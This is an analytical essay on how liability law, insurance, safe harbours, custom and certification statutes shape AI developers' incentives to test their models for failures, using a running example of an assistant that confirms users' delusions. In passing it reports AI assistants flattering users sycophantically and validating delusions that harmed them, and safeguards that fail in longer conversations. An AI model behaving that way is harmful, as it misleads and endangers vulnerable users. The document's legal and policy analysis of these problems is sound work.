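Suppose the developer in the long-conversation example runs its 2,000 scripted conversations, and the assistant confirms a delusion in ten of them. The developer now has a dated document showing that it knew about the failure. It must fix the assistant or be ready to tell a jury why it didn't. A competitor that never ran the test may have the same failure but no such document. Whether the competitor is better off depends on how courts treat its ignorance.

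### Shavell's model

The standard economic analysis of this problem is Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). It examines which liability rules lead a company to find out about a danger when doing so is worth the cost.

In an example with invented figures, a developer is about to release an AI model that has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, it will cause $100 million of harm. A $3 million test would show whether it is dangerous, and a $20 million fix would remove the danger.

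Without the test, the expected harm is $10 million. The fix costs more than that, so it isn't worth buying for a model that is probably safe. With the test, the developer buys the fix only if the model turns out to be dangerous, and the expected cost is

$3m + 10% × $20m = $5m

The test therefore saves society $5 million on average. Whether the developer runs it depends on who pays for the harm:

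| Rule | Developer's expected cost without the test | With the test | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10m | $5m | Test |
| Negligence, judged by what it knew | $0 | $5m | Don't test |
| Negligence, judged by what it should have learned | $10m | $5m | Test |

Under strict liability, the developer pays for any harm, so it wants to keep the total cost of precautions and harm as low as possible. If a court judges it only by what it knew, a developer that never tested its model acted reasonably in not buying a $20 million fix for a 10% risk of $100 million in harm. It pays nothing, and the victims bear the expected loss of $10 million. If the court considers what the developer should have learned, a developer that skipped a worthwhile test has to pay for the harm the test would have prevented.

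When courts consider only actual knowledge, liability discourages testing mainly if precautions are too expensive to justify without test results. If the fix cost $8 million instead of $20 million, a reasonable developer that had not tested would buy it anyway, because the expected harm is $10 million. Testing first would cost only $3.8 million on average, so the developer would test to avoid buying a fix it probably doesn't need.

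Negligence usually depends on what a developer should have known, so in theory it gives developers good reason to test. But actual knowledge matters for some claims, such as the aiding and abetting claim in *Garcia*, and for punitive damages.

### Too much testing or too little

Negligence law can also lead companies to test too much. In *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Bajtelsmit and Thistle recount an argument by Louis Kaplow and Shavell that a company gains more from information than society does, because a company that takes due care doesn't pay for the harm that still occurs.

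Suppose the test costs $7 million and the fix removes only $80 million of the $100 million in harm. With the test, society's expected cost is $7 million plus 10% of $40 million ($20 million for the fix and $20 million in remaining harm), or $11 million. That is more than the $10 million expected without the test, so the test isn't worth running. But if courts expect every developer to know whether its model is dangerous, the developer will run it. Its own expected cost would be $9 million with the test, because the victims would bear the remaining harm, compared with $10 million without it.

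One of Shavell's rules, which Bajtelsmit and Thistle call conditional negligence, avoids this by having the court first decide whether the test was worth running. A developer would then be liable for skipping a worthwhile test but would owe nothing for skipping the $7 million one. The rule is attractive, but as with the Hand formula, a court would have to estimate how likely the danger seemed before anyone tested for it.

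Courts will sometimes get this wrong, and many victims never sue. In the original example, where the fix removes all the harm, testing saves the developer money only if it expects to pay for the harm more than half the time. If the developer expects to pay only 40% of the time, skipping the test costs $4 million on average, while running it costs $5 million. The same problem arises under strict liability whenever victims have trouble proving what hurt them.

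Skipping a test can make a case against the developer harder to prove, since the family must usually show that the test would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks this obstacle is smaller than it looks because courts often relax the rules on causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court said that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain type of accident more likely, and such an accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. A court that applied this reasoning to skipped tests would remove much of the advantage of not testing.

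It could do less about a developer that can't afford to pay a judgment in full. A start-up with $30 million in assets can't lose more than $30 million, so a 10% chance of a $100 million judgment costs it only $3 million on average. The start-up would save money by skipping the $3 million test and the possible fix, even if courts made no mistakes.

### How insurance changes the choice

A developer that hasn't tested its model could buy insurance instead of testing. At a fair price, the premium is $10 million, and the developer faces no further risk. Testing costs half as much on average, but the bill is uncertain, at $3 million if the model is safe and $23 million if it is dangerous.

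Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this uncertainty classification risk. They show that a company that dislikes risk may prefer to remain ignorant and insured, even under strict liability or under a negligence rule that penalises ignorance. A large developer would be unlikely to pay an extra $5 million to avoid a possible $23 million bill, but a small one might if it couldn't survive that bill.

A better insurance policy can solve the problem. Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe one in which the insurer gives a rebate to companies that test, discover a danger and take the extra precautions. In this example, the insurer could charge $2 million and pay for the $20 million fix if the test showed that the model was dangerous. Including the cost of the test, the developer would pay $5 million whatever the result, so it would no longer have a reason to avoid finding out.

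This result holds only if insurers know which developers have tested. If they can't tell, a developer that has secretly discovered a danger could pose as an ignorant one and buy cover at the average price. Insurers therefore have their own reasons to demand test reports. They can also raise premiums at renewal, so an insured developer still pays something for past carelessness.

How much insurance matters depends on how often defendants pay from their own pockets. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite studies finding that American doctors rarely do, and that victims usually recover no more than the policy's limit. An AI company that expected the same treatment would care more about its premium than about the harm itself.

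### Ramakrishnan's case for outside regulation

Shavell's simplest examples assume that a test gives a clear answer and that a fix removes the danger. Developers often have neither a clear answer nor a complete fix. The safeguard described earlier for long conversations would still leave 125 failures a day, and a developer that had measured them would have a record of every user group it had failed to protect. That record might prove that the developer took reasonable care, but it could also help the family prove that the assistant causes such injuries and that the developer knew.

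Ramakrishnan thinks liability gives companies an incentive not to investigate, to ignore troubling results or to keep them secret. Fear of bad publicity already creates this incentive, but lawsuits strengthen it. In other dangerous industries, regulators can counter this incentive by ordering tests, recalls or disclosure. AI developers have far less to fear from regulators, whose rules for AI mostly concern catastrophes.

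He doesn't think strict liability would solve the problem. A plaintiff would no longer need to prove carelessness, but proof that the company knew of the danger could still bring punitive damages and a larger award for pain and suffering. Proof of causation would hurt the company even more, since it would be most of what the plaintiff needed. It is harder to prove that a particular model helped with a cyberattack if the developer published its weights than if the attacker used the developer's own servers, which keep logs. A developer might therefore prefer to publish the weights, even though that is riskier. Under negligence, a court could at least find that choice careless.

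This appears to contradict Shavell, whose model favours strict liability. The two differ mainly in their assumptions about evidence. Shavell assumes that victims can always prove what injured them, so a developer can't save money by leaving the cause obscure. Ramakrishnan's assumption is more realistic for AI, particularly for open-weight models and for harms with many other causes, such as psychosis.

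He suggests that a legislature could make a developer that lost a lawsuit pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable measures to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, the developer's officers and directors could be personally liable for failing to hire them. In the example where the developer expects to pay only 40% of the time, extra damages of 50% would raise the average cost of skipping the test to $6 million, more than the $5 million cost of running it.

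Even so, Ramakrishnan doubts that such penalties would be enough. They can't deter a company whose model causes more damage than the company can pay for, and society depends on the leading developers to find risks that nobody yet understands. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate, and must give independent experts or officials the power to check their work before anyone is hurt.

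His argument is most convincing for new risks that only the developer can discover. It is weaker for confirmed delusions, because researchers and rival companies already study them and a developer could hardly claim not to know about them.

### Safe harbours and privilege

Lawmakers could also reduce the legal risk of testing with a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some kinds of liability if it meets stated conditions. The effect depends on those conditions. If the law excused any developer that ran the $3 million test, the developer's cheapest option would be to run the test, ignore the result and release the model. Society would then bear $13 million in expected costs, more than if nobody had tested.

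A useful safe harbour would therefore have to require the developer to act on what it found. In the most defensible version, which is narrow, if a developer promptly disclosed a failure and took reasonable steps to correct it, plaintiffs such as the man's family could still recover compensation but could not use the test to seek punitive damages. Other developers would learn about the failure from the disclosure. The parties might dispute whether the steps were reasonable, so a developer could not be certain of this protection.

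American evidence law already contains a similar compromise. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove that the defendant was negligent or that its product was defective. Otherwise, a company might delay the improvement until the case was over. But many courts don't apply the rule to the investigation that led to the improvement, so the family might be able to use the developer's tests as evidence even if they couldn't use its new safeguard.

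Some companies try to protect an investigation from disclosure by having their lawyers run it. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, but not the underlying facts, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). The family's lawyers couldn't demand an engineer's confidential memo to the company's lawyer, but they could ask the engineer under oath how often the assistant had confirmed delusions.

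A separate protection for documents prepared because of a lawsuit is also limited. After hackers stole customer data from the bank Capital One, its lawyers had a security firm investigate. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over the report because the bank had not shown that the report would have been much different without the prospect of litigation. Tests that a developer runs before every release would be even harder to protect.

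A broader privilege for safety tests would probably do more harm than good. Injured people would lose access to some of the best evidence, and a company might restrict who could read the results in order to keep the privilege. The engineers who need to fix the assistant might then see only a summary, and outside researchers might see nothing.

### Protected reports

Aviation protects reports without making all the evidence secret. NASA's reporting system protects pilots who report unintentional violations within ten days, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. After a crash, federal law bars people who sue for damages from using the National Transportation Safety Board's final report as evidence, but allows them to use its investigators' factual findings.

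AI developers could have a similar arrangement. A developer that found ten confirmed delusions in its tests would report them to an agency, and nobody could use the report itself to prove fault. A court could still examine the transcripts and internal messages. This protection resembles the rule that a drug maker's report of a side effect isn't an admission that the drug caused it.

Immunity from penalties may not, by itself, draw as many reports from AI companies as it does from pilots. A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude knows that air traffic controllers may have noticed, and so has a reason to report the mistake in exchange for immunity. A developer may be the only one who knows that its assistant failed a test, and may never be penalized if it says nothing. Immunity would probably work best together with a duty to report.

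### Compulsory tests and outside access

If testing is compulsory, developers can't choose to remain ignorant. In Shavell's example, a developer that had to run the $3 million test would know if its model was dangerous. It would then buy the fix even if it were liable only for dangers it knew about, because leaving a known danger in place would expose it to $100 million in damages. A required test is also less embarrassing in court, since running it doesn't suggest that the developer suspected a problem.

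A requirement to test for failures is hard to write. A regulator can list the dangers it knows about, but a developer could still avoid looking for new ones or run the required tests without much effort. Audits help with the second problem if the auditors check how hard the testers tried.

Outside evaluators can look for failures that a developer would prefer not to find, and their findings are harder for the developer to hide. But Ramakrishnan points out that many of these evaluators used to work at the companies they now examine and may still have friends or investments there. They also depend on those companies for access to models, so an evaluator that embarrasses a developer might lose that access. A legal right of access would make that threat less effective.

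### How developers have behaved

Nobody can count the tests that companies decided not to run, so the evidence about behaviour is indirect. Some of it suggests that lawsuits haven't stopped developers from investigating. OpenAI published its estimates of users in distress two months after the Raines sued it. Testing also gives developers a defence they couldn't otherwise use. In its answer to the Raines, quoted by Ramakrishnan, OpenAI said that GPT-4o had passed "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health".

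Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI, Fortune (2024) reported. He also thought the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. Two months later, Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage was leaving OpenAI and had complained of growing limits on what he could say in published research. Neither report attributes the restrictions to fear of lawsuits, and concern for the company's reputation would also explain them.

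The most serious recent dispute is about three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said on 9 October that it had dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company gave no further details.

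The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers say he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that the researchers fear the company may retreat from a recent safety commitment, which OpenAI denies.

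In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they followed the working norms of the time. They warn that if conduct that was normal a month earlier can now lead to sudden dismissal, their former colleagues will have to guess what is allowed. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI answered the letter with an internal memo as well as its public statement.

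The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A company can have good reasons to control sensitive information, even when sharing it with an evaluator it invited, and the material might include security details or users' data. But OpenAI hasn't said publicly which policy each researcher broke, so outsiders can't judge whether the rules were as clear as it says. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports another change at the company in 2026, but notes that the timing doesn't prove a connection with the Hugging Face incident.

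The dismissals are also weak evidence about the effect of liability, since neither side has said that OpenAI was trying to avoid creating evidence for lawsuits. The company did have reason to think about lawsuits. Five days after its statement, eight states sued it, citing internal critics and its own account of the Hugging Face incident. Whatever OpenAI's motive, employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. Clear written rules about what staff may share, agreed before an investigation starts, would protect both the company's secrets and the people who report its failures.

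## Should evaluation and red teaming set the baseline?

Even a developer whose staff can report everything they find needs to know how much it was supposed to find. In the long-conversation example, the jury would have to compare what the developer knew with what it could reasonably have known, and the two sides would argue for different baselines.

### Four possible baselines

The lowest baseline is what the developer's own tests found. A court could instead ask what the tests that leading developers customarily run would have found, or what any test worth its cost would have found. The highest baseline is what anyone could have found with the best available science.

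Suppose the developer releases the assistant in December 2026 after checking 10,000 random conversations and finding nothing wrong. In its first month, the assistant holds 1.5 billion conversations and confirms about 7,500 delusions, and seven or eight users are seriously harmed.

| Baseline | Should the developer have known on release day? | After a month? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own tests | No. They found nothing. | No, unless someone complained or its staff chose to look. |
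| Leading developers' customary tests | Perhaps. OpenAI tests for this kind of danger, but one company's practice may not be a custom. | Probably, if monitoring for signs of psychosis is customary. |
| Any test worth its cost | Yes. A few hundred long conversations with simulated deluded users would probably have revealed the failure. | Yes. One reviewer with a classifier could have found a case in about three weeks. |
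| Best available science | Yes. | Yes, within days. |

The first baseline gives developers a reason not to look for failures, and what it expects them to know hardly changes, however many people are harmed. Few people would defend it except for claims that require actual knowledge.

The third depends on how likely the failure seemed before anyone tested for it. With the figures used earlier, a $200,000 test that could lead to a net gain of $16.8 million is worth running if the chance of finding the failure is at least 1.2%. By December 2026, after OpenAI's published estimates and several lawsuits about delusions, a reasonable developer would have put the chance well above that. In 2022, a reasonable developer might have put it lower. Courts may not do this arithmetic. Wright, in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, finds that they rarely mention this kind of cost-benefit test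 and almost never decide cases by it.

Read literally, the highest baseline would make almost every AI failure discoverable from the first day. Discovering a drug's side effect may take a laboratory, a long trial and thousands of patients, which limits what scientists could have discovered by a given date. But anyone willing to type for several hours could discover that an assistant confirms delusions. To avoid counting almost every failure as discoverable, a court would have to ask whether anyone had a good reason to run the test, which is close to asking whether the test was worth its cost.

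### What a test can settle

Tests have practical advantages as a baseline. A jury can see how many conversations the developer ran, how long they lasted and who graded them, and an expert can often repeat the work. This is firmer evidence than lawyers' competing descriptions of what a reasonable person would have anticipated. A baseline of competent testing also rewards developers that run the tests, because they learn what the court will later assume they knew.

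Developers already have reason to keep records of testing, monitoring and human oversight. JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* advises companies to rely on these records now that California no longer lets them blame the AI's autonomy, and notes that many don't keep them.

The main objection is that tests cover only what somebody thought to test. OpenAI's sycophantic update passed its planned evaluations because none of them measured sycophancy. If the baseline were what the usual tests would have revealed, the company could have argued that it couldn't have known about the fault, even though the public noticed it within three days.

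A developer can also use a passed test as a defence. GPT-4o reliably refused single requests for self-harm instructions but did worse in OpenAI's later tests with several turns. If single requests were the standard method in 2024, a rule that required only standard methods would excuse OpenAI even if it should have tried longer conversations. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) warns of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of making their products safer.

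These objections are much stronger against using tests to excuse a developer than against using them to show what it should have known. The developer has little excuse for missing the delusions if competent testing would have revealed them. But a clean result from its own tests shows only that those tests did not reveal the failure.

Evaluations and red teaming are also evidence for different parts of the family's case. One successful red-team conversation may be enough to make that kind of harm foreseeable. The jury also needs a failure rate, from an evaluation or real use, to decide what precautions were reasonable.

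### Custom and *The T.J. Hooper*

The leading American case on whether an industry can set its own standard involved two tugboats, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*. In March 1928 each was towing three coal barges north from Virginia. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight in fair weather. A gale rose the next day, and each tug lost a barge off New Jersey. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, but neither tug received them because the owner had not supplied radios and the masters' private sets weren't working.

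According to CaseBriefsCo's *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge found that coastal tugs used radio almost universally. On appeal, Judge Learned Hand wrote that only one company supplied its tugs with radios, but the court still held the tugs liable (*The T.J. Hooper*, 1932). Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually what people commonly do, but wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device and "never may set its own tests, however persuasive be its usages".

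Lawyers often quote that remark, but the court didn't need it to decide the case. Hand pointed out that there was no settled custom, because some tugs had radios and others did not. So he only had to conclude that the companies that thought radios necessary were right and the others were too slack.

That narrower reasoning could help the family more than the famous remark. They could point to OpenAI's tests of long conversations and argue that the defendant was too slack, without having to prove that every leading developer runs such tests. The defendant might reply that a radio was a proven device, whereas even the experts who reviewed ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI sometimes disagreed about which ones were acceptable. That would be a good answer in a borderline case, but a poor one when an assistant has told a man that his doctors are poisoning him.

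Hand also had unusually good evidence of what careful people would have done with a forecast. Four other tows had put in at the Breakwater that day after the morning report, which was milder than the evening one. In an AI case, the closest equivalent would be evidence that another developer saw a similar test result and delayed its release. Such evidence is valuable because that developer made its decision before it knew about the injury.

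### Why doctors could set their own standard

Medicine was traditionally the main exception to Hand's rule. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, explains that twentieth-century scholars believed customary practice decided whether a doctor had been negligent. On this view, a doctor who followed customary practice was not negligent, even if that practice was poor.

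Defenders of this privilege argued mainly that jurors without medical training should not condemn a treatment most doctors use, and that doctors can be trusted to put patients ahead of profit. The Arizona Supreme Court used the second argument to explain why doctors, unlike car engineers, could set their own standard.

AI developers can make the first argument too, since few jurors could design an evaluation. But jurors also decide cases about drugs and car designs, with help from experts. The second argument applies poorly to AI companies because they compete for users, and a flattering assistant may be more popular than a safe one.

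Doctors are also losing the privilege of having custom set their standard of care. Peters found that about 40% of states had adopted a reasonable-care test by 2000, and that courts elsewhere often let experts say what was acceptable instead of what was usual. In 2024 the American Law Institute completed a new Restatement on malpractice, which requires doctors to provide the care that their peers regard as competent. Custom informs that standard but does not determine it, according to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* adds that juries can sometimes override a customary practice that falls short.

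Peters's objections to custom also apply to AI. A rule based on custom protects obsolete methods. In one of his examples, cancer surgeons were so sure of the radical mastectomy that they blocked trials of it for decades while thousands of women had a worthless operation. Such a rule also exposes early adopters of better methods to liability. OpenAI's replays of real conversations, for example, predicted large changes in misbehaviour much better than its usual difficult prompts did. A developer that switched entirely to replays might learn more about its model while departing from custom.

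Custom is also hard to prove. Peters notes that medical experts often cannot know what share of doctors would have acted as the defendant did. AI companies keep many of their tests private, so the family might need documents from the defendant's competitors to show which tests were usual.

### Rane's presumption

Rane would have courts adopt two rebuttable presumptions. Because developers have far more information than anyone else about how their models behave, a court would presume that AI behaviour is more unpredictable than human behaviour, and the developer would have to produce evidence about its own model to rebut this. The court would also presume that nobody should use AI for decisions with a significant possibility of harming people, unless the companies that build or use the system showed otherwise.

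Regulators would also assume that people will mistakenly credit AI systems with human-like understanding. Developers would have to study this tendency in their safety evaluations and publish the results. Rane would let regulators encourage openness through mandates, rewards or, in exceptional or low-risk cases, safe harbours.

There are four ways to rebut the presumptions:

| What the developer would offer | Its effect in the long-conversation example |
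|---|---|
| A published analysis of the model's behaviour, including expected failure modes | The developer would have to report how the assistant behaves in long conversations, or leave a visible gap. |
| Independent tests on a representative sample of all actual uses | A sample of 10,000 conversations would probably miss the failure. |
| Data and code that outsiders can check, in confidence if necessary | An expert could see whether the test conversations were long enough. |
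| A review before anyone puts the model to a new use | A deployer would need one before turning the assistant into a companionship app. |

Rane also lists questions for judges to ask, including who supplied the test data, whether an outsider confirmed that the test sample was representative, whether the developer removed embarrassing examples, and whether it looked for known technical faults such as bias. Judges would also ask whether unpredictable behaviour could do serious harm and whether a person could override the system.

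One of Rane's examples is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. Under the presumption, the company would have to show what it had done to test the car around pedestrians. It would also have a reason to disclose in advance that such testing was limited, and a city could then keep the cars off busy streets. Without such a rule, victims may struggle to get basic facts. In a recent case against Tesla, which ended in a $329 million jury verdict, the plaintiffs had to hire a forensic expert to recover crash data that the company had long said it didn't have.

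The proposal's great strength is that it treats unpredictability as a reason to demand evidence rather than as an excuse. The system cards published by the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do report tests of how their models could go wrong, so Rane overstates the lack of disclosure by writing that these companies publish none. The proposal's larger changes would be independent testing and access to the data.

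A representative sample is a poor way to find a rare failure, so Rane's second ground would also need to include targeted tests. And no one can assemble a sample of all actual uses of a general-purpose model before people start using it. The presumption against harmful decisions suits a self-driving car or a hiring tool better than an assistant, because the assistant's developer would say that the man himself decided to stop his medicine.

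The presumption's effect would also depend on what a developer gains by rebutting it. Rane says only that developers who take these steps would fulfil their legal burden and be "more protected from litigation risk". If that meant they could not lose, the tests would become the shield that critics fear. It would be safer if rebutting the presumption returned the case to the ordinary rules, so that the family could still prove that a particular missing test would have revealed the delusions.

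### Voluntary standards as evidence

Kierans and colleagues argue that a framework such as the AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, may carry weight in negligence cases even though it is voluntary. Their main authority is the tugboat case, which supports them only in part. Hand was explaining why a court may demand more than an industry's usual practice, so the case shows that following a standard may not be enough, but not that ignoring one is careless.

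The better argument is that a published standard can be evidence of what experts thought useful and practical before the injury, even if few companies follow it. Peters cites studies in which almost half of doctors did not follow clinical guidelines, yet the new malpractice Restatement embraces guidelines that rest on good evidence.

How much a standard proves depends on how specific it is. A standard that required developers to test assistants in conversations of at least 100 exchanges would be strong evidence against a company that stopped at five. A general requirement to identify and manage risks would prove little. Kierans and colleagues want the framework to do more to prevent "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts, which researchers found in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster. They also want companies to record why they accepted particular risks. That record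 would show a jury whether the developer had decided against testing long conversations or had never considered it.

### Certification as a defence

Some lawmakers have considered giving tests more weight by protecting developers that pass them. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the original version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let a developer defend itself against certain injury claims by showing that an approved private body had certified its model.

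Legislators weakened this protection in stages. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a May 2025 version in which certification created only a presumption of reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut with evidence. The presumption was gone by January 2026. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists the state's Chamber of Commerce and its association of plaintiffs' lawyers among the opponents. TechNet, an industry group, complained that the bill now lacked clear incentives.

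The final law, which the governor signed in September 2026, makes an audit under its standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable either. The law treats its standards much as Hand treated custom.

Audits remain voluntary under this law, and a jury may not learn much from them about delusions. The law defines them as checks of the internal controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) analyses a June 2026 version of the bill, which would have had a state commission write a more advanced standard covering foreseeable uses and misuses. The final law has no such commission.

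Illinois's act of July 2026 is the first in any state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Developers must keep the full audit reports for as long as they offer the model and for five more years (DLA Piper, 2026). A plaintiff could therefore ask a court for a report that dates from before the injury. But these auditors also check compliance with a law about catastrophic risks.

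Other lawmakers are taking different approaches. Fathom (2026), the group that sponsored SB 813, reports that Virginia has ordered a study of independent verifiers. Colorado has repealed both a duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the defences that went with its AI law, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The draft Great American AI Act would require two audits a year and protect the verifiers from liability, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. That protection might attract more verifiers, but it would also remove one of their reasons to be careful.

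A certificate's reliability depends on who issues it. BSA, a software industry group, opposed SB 813 partly because it thought the bill did too little to ensure that verifiers were competent. Under the final law, companies may pay the verifiers who assess them, though the fee can't depend on the result. A developer could still choose a verifier known for being easy to satisfy.

Certification would be more useful if courts limited it to what the verifier examined. If a verifier had tested 2,000 long conversations with simulated deluded users, that would be good evidence that the developer took care over this failure in that version of the model. It would be little evidence of care over the next version, or over a companionship app that remembers months of conversation. A general presumption of reasonable care would cover all of these, as well as failures nobody had tested for.

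### Smaller developers, published weights and untested uses

A testing baseline could favour the largest companies. AI Frontiers points out that these companies have whole compliance teams, while smaller ones may lack the money and expertise to keep up with different state laws. Qualified auditors are also in short supply. Illinois responds by applying its audit rule only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

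Asking whether a test was worth its cost already adjusts the standard to the number of people at risk. Suppose a small company's assistant has the same fault but holds only 50,000 conversations a day. It would confirm a delusion about once every four days, and the expected loss would be about $45,600 a year. A $200,000 test would not be worth its cost. But 600 targeted conversations at, say, $3 each would cost $1,800, which the company could hardly call unaffordable.

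The number of users is a better guide than revenue or staff, because a start-up with 20 employees may have ten million users. Resources still affect which method is reasonable. For example, a newcomer has no old conversations to replay, though it can use public collections. A company that builds on another developer's model can also ask for that developer's results.

When a developer publishes its model's weights, an expert can later run a test the developer didn't run, on exactly the same version, even years afterward. That makes it easier to establish what testing would have found. But other people can retrain the model and remove its safeguards, so tests of the original may be a poor guide to the versions people use. If removing the safeguards is cheap and common, a reasonable developer would also test the model without them. A month after release, a developer that published its weights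 would still know less about how its model fails than one that runs its own assistant.

Nobody can test every use of a general-purpose model, and a developer should not be liable merely because it missed an unusual one. That does not excuse a failure to test long personal conversations, which are not unusual. When a use is unusual, the company that chose it can often test it better than the original developer can. The original developer's excuse weakens once it can see from its own data that many people are using the model that way.

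### Judging old tests

Years may pass between a release and a trial. Fathom sympathises with a future juror who has to decide whether a company chose reasonable evaluations ten years earlier, when the field was new and disorganised. It also doubts that the verdict would teach other companies much, because the technology would have changed by then. Fathom would rather have experts set the standard in advance and keep updating it.

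Even good judges can assess past conduct by present conditions. In July 1932 Hand wrote that a suitable radio "can now be got at small cost", but the tugs had needed one in March 1928. The cost and difficulty of testing an AI model can also change a great deal in four years. A test that an expert runs in an afternoon for a trial might have taken a team several weeks when the developer released the model.

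A dated standard would help with this problem. The June version of SB 813 would have required the state to review its standards every year and publish the date of each standard and its latest revision. A juror could then have looked up what experts expected when the model was released. Until such records exist, the best substitutes are test plans, audit reports and published research from the time. These can help either side, since they may show that other developers had already started running a test the developer hadn't run, or that nobody had yet proposed it.

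### How quickly the baseline should rise

A developer can reasonably know more about how its model fails once people use it, so a baseline fixed on release day would soon be out of date. It is harder to decide how long the developer should have to respond to a report of a failure.

Suppose that on the tenth day a relative sends the developer a transcript in which the assistant confirms a delusion. Staff could rerun that conversation the same day, then run the targeted test within a few days and start reading flagged conversations. The search that would take one reviewer three weeks would take 14 reviewers about a day, for about the same wages.

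Delay harms users. With the figures used earlier, the assistant causes expected losses of about $125,000 a day, and the safeguard would prevent half of them. Drug makers have 15 days to report a serious and unexpected event. In that time, about four more users would suffer serious harm, so 15 days seems a generous limit for finding out whether a well-documented report describes a real and recurring failure.

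Correcting the failure may reasonably take longer. A hurried repair could cause a new fault, as OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic. But a developer can often reduce the danger in the meantime, as OpenAI did by changing the system prompt before it finished withdrawing the update. A vague complaint that an assistant "seems strange" would justify much less urgency than a transcript, since a company with millions of users will receive many such complaints.

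A failure that one developer discovers should also change what others are expected to test. Medicine shows how slowly this can happen if everyone waits for a custom to form. Peters reports that 15 years after a major study showed the value of strict glucose control, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of tests each year. Even an annual review of standards would be slow for AI, because GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year. Once a rival has published a test of whether a model confirms users' delusions, a developer could usually run it before its own next major update. If the rival keeps the result private, a court should not treat other companies as if they had seen it.
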